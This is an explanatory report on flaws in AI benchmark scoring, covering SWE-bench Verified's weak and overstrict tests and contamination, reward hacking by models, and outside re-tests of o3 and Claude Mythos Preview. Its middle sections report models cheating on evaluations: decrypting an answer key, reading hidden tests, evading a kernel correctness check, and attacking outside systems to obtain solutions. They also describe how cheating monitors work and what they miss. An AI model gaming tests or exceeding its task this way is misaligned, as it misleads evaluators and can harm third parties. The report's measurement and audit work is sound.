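SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks based on real bug reports. It became a standard measure of how well AI systems can program, and developers routinely reported scores on it when they released a model. Some of its tests fail correct solutions, and others pass incorrect ones. Some of the answers were also in models' training data. OpenAI, which had helped create the benchmark in August 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

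### From a bug report to a pass or fail

The tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A user reports a problem as an "issue". A developer then proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, often with tests (short programs that check how the code behaves). If the maintainers approve the change, they merge it into the main version.

The original SWE-bench, a 2023 collection of 2,294 tasks, reuses this material. An agent receives the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix, and submits its changes to that code as a patch. The grader then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. Some failed on the old code and passed after the developer's fix, so they should show whether the patch solves the problem. Others passed both before and after the fix, and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The patch succeeds only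 if it passes all of them.

The developers wrote the tests to check their own fix, so a correct patch can fail because it lacks a detail that isn't in the issue. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue reported that the software ignored one of its settings. To pass, a patch had to produce a warning with the exact wording the developers had settled on in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

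### The 2024 review and GPT-4o's score

OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators and 93 software developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three people independently rated each task for faults in the description and the tests, on a scale from 0 to 3, and a single rating of 2 or more removed it. They flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. The review removed 68.3% of the tasks in total, leaving about 540, from which OpenAI chose the 500 in SWE-bench Verified.

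With a scaffold called Agentless, GPT-4o had solved 16% of the original benchmark. With the same scaffold, it solved 33.2% of the new one.

The new tasks were also easier on average, but this explains little of the increase. The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than an hour for 77.8% of the original tasks and 91% of the new ones. Even if GPT-4o had solved none of the longer tasks, the larger share of short ones would have raised its score only from 16% to 18.7% (16 × 91/77.8). Short tasks vary in difficulty too, so OpenAI compared the scores within each difficulty level, averaged over several scaffolds. Scores rose within the levels, most clearly in the two easiest, which contained the most tasks.

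Some of the removed tasks were solvable. If GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the 31.7% of tasks that survived the review, those tasks account for 10.5 points of its original 16% score, and the other 5.5 points came from solving about 8% of the removed tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that its filter was probably too strict. A vague description can make a task harder without making it unfair, and some of the increase in score probably comes from removing such tasks.

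### Wrong patches that passed

The 2024 review concentrated on tests that were too strict. Later studies found many that were too weak.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 passing patches from three agents. The benchmark's grader runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the patches failed, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 points on average. They then used a language model to write tests that compared the patches with the developers' fixes, and 29.6% of the patches gave different results from the fixes.

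A difference doesn't prove that a patch is wrong, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of these cases by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide on the remaining 51. One of the wrong patches removed a mistaken error message about imaginary coordinates by switching off the check in the affected mode, so the software no longer caught coordinates that really were imaginary. Extrapolating from the 22 cases, they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong and that scores were about 6 points too high. With two-thirds of the sample undecided, the true figure could be much higher.

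Some errors came from the software that read the test results. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that this software misread results spanning more than one line, sometimes mistaking a comment for the name of a test. Repairing the software changed the list of required tests for 271 of the 500 tasks and exposed 79 wrong patches that had passed. New tests for another 26 tasks exposed 92 such patches. Together, these corrections lowered the leading score in December 2024 from 55% to 53.6% and changed 11 of the 45 rankings.

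*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a more aggressive method and produced a much larger correction. A language model wrote extra tests for the code each fix affected. It also wrote plausible but wrong patches, and then more tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches from the 30 best agents that had previously passed, or 19.8%. The average score fell by 14.6 points. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

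New tests can also be too strict. A manual check found this fault in 53 of the 500 tasks, and the researchers corrected those tests before calculating the results above. Excluding those tasks instead reduces the average drop to 11.2 points. Some of the remaining tests are debatable. One rejected 25 patches for not converting a database password to text, which matters only if someone supplies a password of another type, such as a number. According to the study's summary, the issue only asks for a change in how the program passes the password on.

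### Would maintainers merge the patches?

Real projects also require more of a patch than passing tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the 12 projects reviewed 296 patches by five models. Most of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, without knowing which patches came from people. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had merged all of them, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68.

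After this adjustment, acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing patches. Their reasons included poor style, damage to other code, and failure to solve the problem. METR also calculated time horizons from the same results. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes based on the tests, but about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. Both estimates are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks are short.

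The lower figures measure something different from the original scores and don't correct them, since clumsy code can still fix a bug. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise a pull request after review. METR expects that better elicitation would solve many of the quality problems.

### Correct patches that failed

Epoch AI's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, June 2025) estimated that 5 to 10% of the tasks were still flawed. Brand and Denain had inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five agents could solve, and found that 14 were invalid.

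OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a larger audit. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on the benchmark and selected the 138 tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one specific solution. One task asked for a change to how a program draws diagrams, but its tests tried to load a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working patch that used any other name failed. In 18.8%, the tests covered features that weren't in the description. For example, one pull request had fixed three issues and its tests checked all three, but the agent received the text of only one. The remaining 5.1%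 had various other faults.

These percentages correspond to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark even if all 362 tasks outside the audit were sound. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still gives the estimate of 5 to 10%, which is well below 16.4%.

METR had found far fewer false rejections than OpenAI. Maintainers in its study reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 issues, and would have accepted a failed patch for only one issue. The sample was small and not random, and maintainers can reject a patch that works, so their review could miss some false rejections. OpenAI deliberately looked where false rejections were most likely.

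*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) extended the search to all 500 tasks. Two language models read each task's description and tests, and a task was flagged as too strict only if both agreed. On tasks people had already assessed, this method caught 89% of the known bad ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones. It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks, or 23%. The 30 best agents solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others.

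Flagged tasks might simply be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen their tests and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, of which 61% now passed. Counting these as successes would add 33 to 60 tasks to each agent's total, with a median of 45, or 9 percentage points. This is an upper bound, because loosened tests can also accept wrong patches. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches also passed.

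### How the errors cancel

Suppose that a share p of an agent's patches pass. If a share a of the passing patches are wrong, and a share r of the failing ones are correct, the share of tasks that the agent has really solved is

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)r.

The following table applies this to a 500-task benchmark, with invented error rates of a = 10% and r = 15%.

| Published score | Wrong patches that passed | Correct patches that failed | Tasks really solved |
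|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (40%) | 20 | 45 | 225 (45%) |
| 300 (60%) | 30 | 30 | 300 (60%) |
| 400 (80%) | 40 | 15 | 375 (75%) |

An agent with a published score of 60% has actually solved 60% of the tasks, but the grader has misjudged 60 of its patches, with 30 false passes and 30 false failures. Correcting only the false passes would lower the score to 54%, and correcting only the false failures would raise it to 66%. Either change would fix real errors but make the score less accurate.

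The same grader underestimates the weaker agent and overestimates the stronger one, because a weak agent has many failures that could be graded wrongly and a strong one has many passes. The published scores therefore rise by 40 points from the first row to the last, while real performance rises by 30.

In practice, the error rates also change as agents improve, because more of their remaining failures are on tasks with unfair tests. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the best 30 agents had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of them had solved. So r is probably higher for strong agents, and false failures matter more for them than the table shows.

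The published correction for weak tests lowers the scores of the 30 best agents by an average of 11 to 15 points. The correction for strict tests raises them by at most 7 to 12 points, depending on the agent, with a median of 9. Subtracting the median rise from the average drop only tentatively suggests that scores were typically a little too high, because nobody has applied both corrections to the same patches and each depends on a language model's judgement of what an issue requires.

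Either correction is much larger than the differences between the leading agents. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found two agents tied for first with 396 tasks solved each and six more within 14 tasks of them, and concluded that the leaderboard can't reliably rank these eight.

### Contamination

The projects behind SWE-bench and their fixes are public, and OpenAI warned in 2024 that some of the fixes were probably in models' training data. It found stronger evidence of this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of these tasks involved the web framework Django, and its tests required a new option called `edit_only` that the task description didn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such an option around version 4.1.

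OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns to draw out what a model had memorized, adjusting its questions as it went. One judge rated how much specific information the model gave, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't supplied it. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's ID alone, including the line numbers of the change.

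OpenAI didn't report how many tasks each model remembered. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) gives an estimate from a similar test that gave models only the identification code and fragments of the issue. Every model showed signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks and could recall parts of the patch or the tests on more than 18%.

The 18% is better evidence of memorised answers. The weakest kind of recall in the study was naming the files or functions that needed changing, which a model that knows the project may guess correctly. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites earlier work in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, but also up to 53% elsewhere.

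A capable model that remembers a fix might have solved the task anyway, so these percentages can't simply be subtracted from the score. Memory matters most where the tests unfairly require details that the description leaves out, because a model that remembers the fix knows those details. Such a test can fail a correct patch from one model and pass a remembered patch from another.

This made further progress on the benchmark hard to interpret. If the 82 tasks with serious faults were impossible, no model could legitimately score above 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and GPT-5.2's 31 suspicious successes accounted for 6.2 points, about as much as that increase. OpenAI concluded that gains increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, stopped publishing its own scores and advised other developers to do the same.

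### Which scores can be corrected

Anyone can correct a grading error if the patches are still available. The official leaderboard publishes them, so several teams could regrade old results without rerunning any agents. Regrading can exactly correct the fault in reading test results, but it can only approximately correct for tests that are too weak or too strict, because people disagree about what an issue requires.

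Many developers announce only a total score. Suppose a model passed 400 of the 500 tasks, and a tester wants to exclude the 82 that OpenAI found faulty. The model may have passed all or none of those 82, so its score on the other 418 could be from 76% to 96%. With a list of the tasks the model passed, the tester could calculate the exact score.

Contamination is harder to correct because nobody can observe how the same model would have scored without seeing the answers. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened the benchmark for signs of memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7 and excluded the flagged tasks from its headline score. That removes the clearest cases, but the screening may miss some fixes the model remembers. If developers can't tell which successes depend on memory, they can only withdraw the score as a measure of ability, as OpenAI did.

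In February 2026, Epoch AI improved its scaffold, test environments and token limits and re-tested the most important models. Their scores rose significantly. Epoch also blocks internet access and deletes each project's later history, so a model can't look up the fix. The new setup elicits more of the models' ability, but re-testing still relies on the same tests, and the models may remember the answers.

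OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in much the same way. Models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249, so OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

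FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, uses a standard closer to METR's and grades a change on whether a project's maintainer would merge it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it in November, according to Anthropic's announcement of the model. A score of about 80% on SWE-bench Verified is consistent with one of about 50% on FrontierCode because the two benchmarks measure different things, and a patch can pass a project's tests even if its maintainers would refuse to merge it.

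## Scores corrected after models were found to have cheated

On SWE-bench Verified, some wrong patches passed because the tests were weak. A model can also pass without doing the task, for example by finding the stored answer or interfering with the program that scores its work. Correcting for this reward hacking has changed some results much more than others. Claude Opus 4.6's score on a web-search benchmark fell by a quarter of a percentage point. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, is either about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores the runs where the model cheated.

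### Three ways to score a hacked run

A score is a lower bound on capability only if the successes it counts are valid. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit of 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. They cheated in 78 of the 210 passes, mostly by finding published solutions online or reading the answer from the systems that ran the test.

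An evaluator can count a cheated pass as a success, count it as a failure or leave it out. *Every Model Cheats* gives the number of passes and clean solves for some of the models, which is enough to calculate their scores all three ways.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved cleanly | 2 | 8 |
| Tasks passed by cheating | 8 | 11 |
| Tasks failed | 13 | 4 |
| Score if cheated passes count as successes | 43% | 83% |
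| Score if they count as failures | 9% | 35% |
| Score if they are left out | 13% | 67% |

Counting cheated passes as failures makes the score a lower bound on the model's ability again, provided the auditors caught all of them. That bound may be far too low, because a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task without it. Excluding the cheated passes assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, which is doubtful if models cheat mostly on tasks they find hard. For Opus 4.8, excluding them also leaves only 12 tasks.

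The choice also affects how models compare. GPT-5.4's ten passes are slightly above the 22-model average of 9.5, but its two clean solves are a third of the average, which is six.

Kouremetis also tried telling the models not to cheat. The sternest prompt listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced the share of tasks on which models tried to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Anti-cheating prompts increased cheating in four models. The amount of cheating therefore depends on the elicitation e as well as on the model.

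Earlier audits had found much less cheating. NIST detected it in 0.3% of its logs from Cybench, another set of hacking tasks. Part of the difference arises because NIST's figure is a share of all attempts, while Kouremetis's headline figure of 37.1% is a share of passes. Kouremetis's 78 cheated passes were 15.4% of all attempts, still about fifty times NIST's figure. NIST had checked each case by hand but warned that its transcript-review tool might have missed others.

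### Sakana AI's speed claims

In February 2025 the start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run calculations on Nvidia's graphics processors. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), Sakana claimed that its kernels ran as much as 10 to 100 times faster than the standard ones in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

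Outsiders who ran Sakana's kernels couldn't reproduce the claimed speedups. One user measured a threefold slowdown, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the problem to a mistake in the code, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*. Within days, Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the test code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the statement.

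The AI CUDA Engineer used evolutionary optimisation, which generates many versions of a program and builds on the best. This makes the search especially vulnerable to a faulty check. A kernel that skips part of the calculation can easily be faster than one that does all of it. If such a kernel passes the check, the search will favour it, so the largest speedups are the most likely to be false.

Sakana had put its kernels in a public archive, where other people could test them. Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces a post in which the company thanked an outside reader for finding the cheating. The exploit affected only some of the kernels. The episode discredits the claimed range of speedups but doesn't show how fast the valid kernels were.

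### How testers look for cheating

Sakana's error was discovered because anyone could time a kernel. To detect cheating in an agent's run, testers usually need the transcript. METR searches its transcripts with language models and keywords, and its staff also read some of them. According to METR's description of the method, several people then check the flagged runs and decide the scores. They count a run as a failure if the cheating is unambiguous and made the attempt look successful.

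AISI used a similar monitor for its July 2026 report on cheating in its cyber tests. A language model read the full record of each run and labelled both the run and each action in it. AISI counted an action as cheating if it was outside the task's scope or against its rules and served as a shortcut to the goal. All five models tried to cheat, though nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates as 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). If the other models had about as many runs as GPT-5.4, chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models.

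These are rates of attempted cheating, and AISI didn't revise any scores because of them. After manual reviews, AISI states that, to the best of its knowledge, its published results contain no undetected cheating. The reliability of that statement depends on how well the reviewers can recognise cheating.

Asking the models about their cheating didn't help much. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and sometimes as allowed. Their written reasoning was also unreliable. Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of a forbidden action in 40% of its cases. Reviewers therefore have to examine the model's actions.

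AISI also tested its monitor on known cases of cheating to estimate how many it misses, which can be used to adjust a score. Suppose a model passes 40 tasks, the monitor flags six of those passes, and it caught three-quarters of the known cases in testing. The expected number of cheated passes is then eight, which leaves about 32 legitimate passes instead of 34. Even 32 may be too high, because known cases are probably easier to detect than those nobody has noticed.

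### Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp

BrowseComp is a set of more than 1,200 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. During Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being evaluated, identified the benchmark and decrypted its answer key, according to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026). Anthropic re-examined the results with better cheating detection and corrected them on 6 March 2026. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model lists the corrections. Anthropic made similar corrections for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

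| Model and setup | Newly flagged solutions | Treatment | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 3 | Marked wrong | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 11 | Run again, 8 correct | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 9 | Marked wrong | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 11 | Run again, 5 correct | 82.62% | 82.07% |

The corrections are small because the new detection flagged fewer than 1% of answers in each setup. They cover every unintended solution it flagged, and the changelog doesn't include the number that involved the answer key.

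For the multi-agent setups, Anthropic blocked the pages that had leaked answers and reran the flagged questions. Opus 4.6 then answered eight of its eleven correctly. Marking all eleven wrong would have lowered its score by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24. Anthropic marked the flagged single-agent solutions wrong without rerunning the questions, so the corrected single-agent scores are probably slightly too low. Rerunning is fairer to the model, but it also gives the model a second attempt that it didn't get on questions it had simply failed.

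Anthropic had made another correction to Opus 4.6's scores on 17 February, after improved detection found three more cases of cheating on Humanity's Last Exam. The score with tools fell from 53.1% to 53.0%. Both corrections were needed because the first checks had missed something, so a score that a developer has already screened for cheating may still need revision.

### METR's horizons with and without hacked runs

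METR has published time horizons for at least three OpenAI models using more than one way of scoring runs in which the model cheated. It normally counts these runs as failures, which gave GPT-5.4 a horizon of about 5.7 hours, according to an article by Smith for Gentic News. Counting them as successes gave a longer horizon. The table shows the figures for the other two models.

| Treatment of hacked runs | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol |
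|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 2 hours 42 minutes | 11.3 hours |
| Counted as successes | 3 hours 50 minutes | more than 270 hours |
| Left out | – | 71 hours |

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, tested in late 2025, the higher figure is 42% above the lower one and well inside the confidence interval of 75 to 350 minutes. METR concluded that the difference would not change its assessment of the model's risks. Excluding seven faulty tasks had almost as large an effect, raising the time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes.

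METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In some runs, the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. The model's estimate changes more than twentyfold depending on how cheating runs are treated.

The effect is so large because METR's estimate depends on failures on long tasks, and counting the hacked runs as successes leaves few such failures. Excluding the hacked runs instead removes all the data for several long tasks, and the resulting interval is 13 to 11,400 hours.

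METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend, to judge that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. This evidence is reasonable to use, but it is a weaker basis for that judgment than a direct measurement, particularly if a model breaks the trend.

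### Rankings

GPT-5.6 Sol's rank among its competitors also depends on how the hacked runs are scored. At 11.3 hours, it is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If the hacked runs were counted as successes, it would be far ahead of both.

Models cheat at different rates, so cheating may distort their ranking as well as inflate their scores. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that includes the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports its highest rate, 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The three Gemini models come from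 the same developer, so knowing who made a model isn't enough to predict how often it cheats.

Differences of this size can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model passes 60 of 100 tasks and cheats on 2% of its passes, while another passes 70 and cheats on 30%. Excluding the passes obtained by cheating, the first model solved about 59 tasks and the second solved 49.

However, Gray Swan's rates can't simply be subtracted from scores on other benchmarks. The test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and its definition of cheating includes behaviour that wouldn't inflate a capability score. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Opportunities to cheat also vary between tests, so correcting a leaderboard's ranking requires an audit of the runs on that leaderboard.

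In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks of command-line agents. Frontier models could hack the graders of 323 tasks (16%) given only the task description. If 16% of a benchmark's tasks were hackable, a model that exploited all of them could score up to 16 percentage points higher than an equally able model that exploited none. Zhong and colleagues propose repairing graders automatically by alternating between attempts to cheat them and fixes. In January 2026, METR took the simpler approach of changing or removing tasks that were easy to hack.

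### Does a forbidden solution reveal a capability?

One argument for giving some credit is that a model that took a shortcut might have succeeded without it. Anthropic's reruns support this argument, since Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 together answered 13 of 22 flagged questions correctly once the leaks were gone. But the other nine original answers had depended on the leaks or on luck, and web questions may be a poor guide to tasks that take hours. Nobody has published comparable reruns of GPT-5.6 Sol's long tasks, where it would matter most whether the model needed the shortcut.

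Cheating may also require skill, since identifying a benchmark and decrypting its answers isn't easy. In cybersecurity, that skill may be close to the one being tested, because real attackers have no reason to follow the rules of an exercise. When a configuration mistake made one of AISI's tasks impossible, the model kept trying until it was running code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's systems. The Decoder also mentions a case in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get a benchmark's solution. Recording such a run only as a failed task would omit the most important thing the model did.

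A score is supposed to predict what a model can do elsewhere, but most shortcuts exist only in the test. Someone who asks for a faster kernel has no use for one that evades Sakana's checker. A company with an unsolved research problem has no answer key for the model to find. NIST says more generally that tasks and scoring have to capture what the evaluator intended to measure.

NIST's definition of solution contamination, one form of cheating, covers information that goes beyond what the designers intended and that would not be available in the realistic setting the test imitates. This standard can decide many cases. Copying a stored answer deserves no credit under it. But if a model exploits an unplanned weakness in a simulated company network, and real networks have the same weakness, an evaluator could reasonably count that as evidence of hacking ability, even if the rules of the exercise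 excluded it. Attacks on the test's own infrastructure belong in a separate finding, because they are evidence of a different ability from the one the task was meant to measure.

Two scores are worth reporting when the choice between them could change a decision or a ranking. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, one main figure and a sentence about the alternative were enough. For GPT-5.6 Sol, reporting only 11.3 hours would have hidden how little METR could conclude from the runs. People deciding whether to rely on a model for ordinary work should use the score that counts cheating as failure, but those assessing its dangers also need the higher score, because the model may be able to complete some of the hacked tasks without cheating.

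## OpenAI's o3 and Claude Mythos Preview re-examined by outsiders

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, its new reasoning model, had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When Epoch AI tested o3 after its release the following April, it solved about 10%. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws. Two months later Epoch AI confirmed a large jump in exploitation, but couldn't tell how much better the model was at finding flaws. In both cases, some of the disagreement arose because different versions of a model shared a name.

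### o3 on FrontierMath

A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, OpenAI's Mark Chen said in December that existing models solved less than 2% of the problems, while o3 could solve over 25% in internal testing with "aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it answers. OpenAI's chart also included a lower score for o3, which Epoch AI's result matched, but Epoch AI did not test the higher figure.

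Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says the gap could be due to a more powerful scaffold, more compute, or different questions. OpenAI may have used a 180-problem version of the benchmark, whereas Epoch AI used 290. The different questions alone probably don't explain the gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means o3 solved 45. If the larger set contained all 180 and o3 solved none of the other 110, it would still have scored 15.5%.

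Compute is a more likely cause. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised its token budget tenfold, to a million tokens per problem, because models were increasingly running out. The o3 test came before that change, so its cap was presumably about 100,000 tokens. If o3 often reached the cap, 10% was too low an estimate even for the released model.

Chen's description doesn't make clear whether o3 made one long attempt at each problem or many short ones. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* cites evidence that the share of problems a model solves at least once rises with the logarithm of the number of attempts. For those solutions to count toward a score, there must also be a way to pick the right answer without seeing the answer key, such as a majority vote.

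The model had also changed. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released o3 for cost and general usefulness, Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reported. But a similar gap had already appeared with the smaller o3-mini, for which OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch AI 11%, according to a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. Differences between the two organisations' methods therefore probably mattered a great deal for o3 too.

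None of these explanations accounts for OpenAI's special access to the benchmark. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 core problems and had the questions and solutions for all but 50 of them. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had not communicated this relationship clearly enough. Access doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the solutions or tuned its scaffold to them. Testing o3 on the 50 withheld problems would be a useful check, but it would reveal only a large advantage, because the standard error on 50 problems is about 6 percentage points at a true success rate of 25%.

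Both scores also came from a faulty set of questions. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed across the whole benchmark. Scores rose across models while rankings stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so both of o3's original scores were probably too low. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main part of the new version.

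### o3 on ARC-AGI

In each puzzle of the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The foundation tested o3 on the same 100 unpublished puzzles in December 2024 and again in April 2025. The comparison is cleaner than the one for FrontierMath because the puzzles and the tester stayed the same.

| Model | Setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
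|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, December 2024 | 6 samples per task | 75.7% |
| o3-preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples per task | 87.5% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Low effort | 41% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Medium effort | 53% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | High effort | Not scored, 37 tasks answered |

The larger December run used about 172 times as much compute. The token counts in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) work out to about 56,000 per sample in both runs, so the extra compute went into more samples, not longer ones. The extra compute added 11.8 points, or about 1.6 for each doubling of compute. At the later list prices the foundation used, the cost per task rose from $26 to $4,560.

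ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was a different model from o3-preview. The released model could process images, OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products, and customers couldn't buy the amount of compute used in December. OpenAI had also trained o3-preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks, but hadn't trained the released model on them directly. ARC Prize hadn't tested a version of o3-preview that lacked this training, so the separate effects of training, compute and product tuning remain unknown.

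Missing answers explain little of the drop. At medium effort, o3 returned answers to 93 of the 100 tasks, and the foundation marked the other seven wrong. Counting all seven as correct would have raised the score to only 60%.

At high effort, missing answers made the score meaningless. o3 solved 82% of the 37 tasks it answered, but these were mostly the easier ones. Counting the other 63 as failures would have given about 30%, less than at low effort. The same happened on the harder ARC-AGI-2, where o3 at high effort answered only 15 of 120 tasks and got about one right. Marking the missing answers wrong in April would have produced a score below 1%, but ARC Prize later published a score of 6.5% for that setting.

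### Why the lower scores didn't refute the higher ones

In the notation for elicitation, December's score was S(m₁, e₁) and April's was S(m₂, e₂). OpenAI had claimed a score for one model with one setup, so a lower score from a different model with a different setup can't contradict it. To refute the claim, someone would have to rerun the December model with the December setup, or show that some of its successes were invalid.

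However, the December ARC result deserves more confidence than the FrontierMath one, because the ARC Prize Foundation ran its own test. OpenAI measured the 25% on FrontierMath without Epoch AI's involvement, barely described the conditions, and the figure remains unconfirmed. The April tests disproved only the assumption that customers would get the performance shown in December.

### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos Preview

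In April 2026, Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview could find software flaws, including thousands that the developers didn't know about, with some in every major operating system and web browser. It also claimed that the model could write exploits, which are inputs or programs that use a flaw to do something unauthorised, such as taking control of a computer.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. The test environment left out Firefox's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, so these exploits alone wouldn't have been enough to take over an ordinary user's machine.

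Another of Anthropic's tests covered about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, and Mythos Preview caused 595. At the highest level, complete control of the program, Mythos Preview succeeded ten times and the older models never did. Anthropic's own figures already suggested that Mythos Preview had improved more at exploiting flaws than at triggering them.

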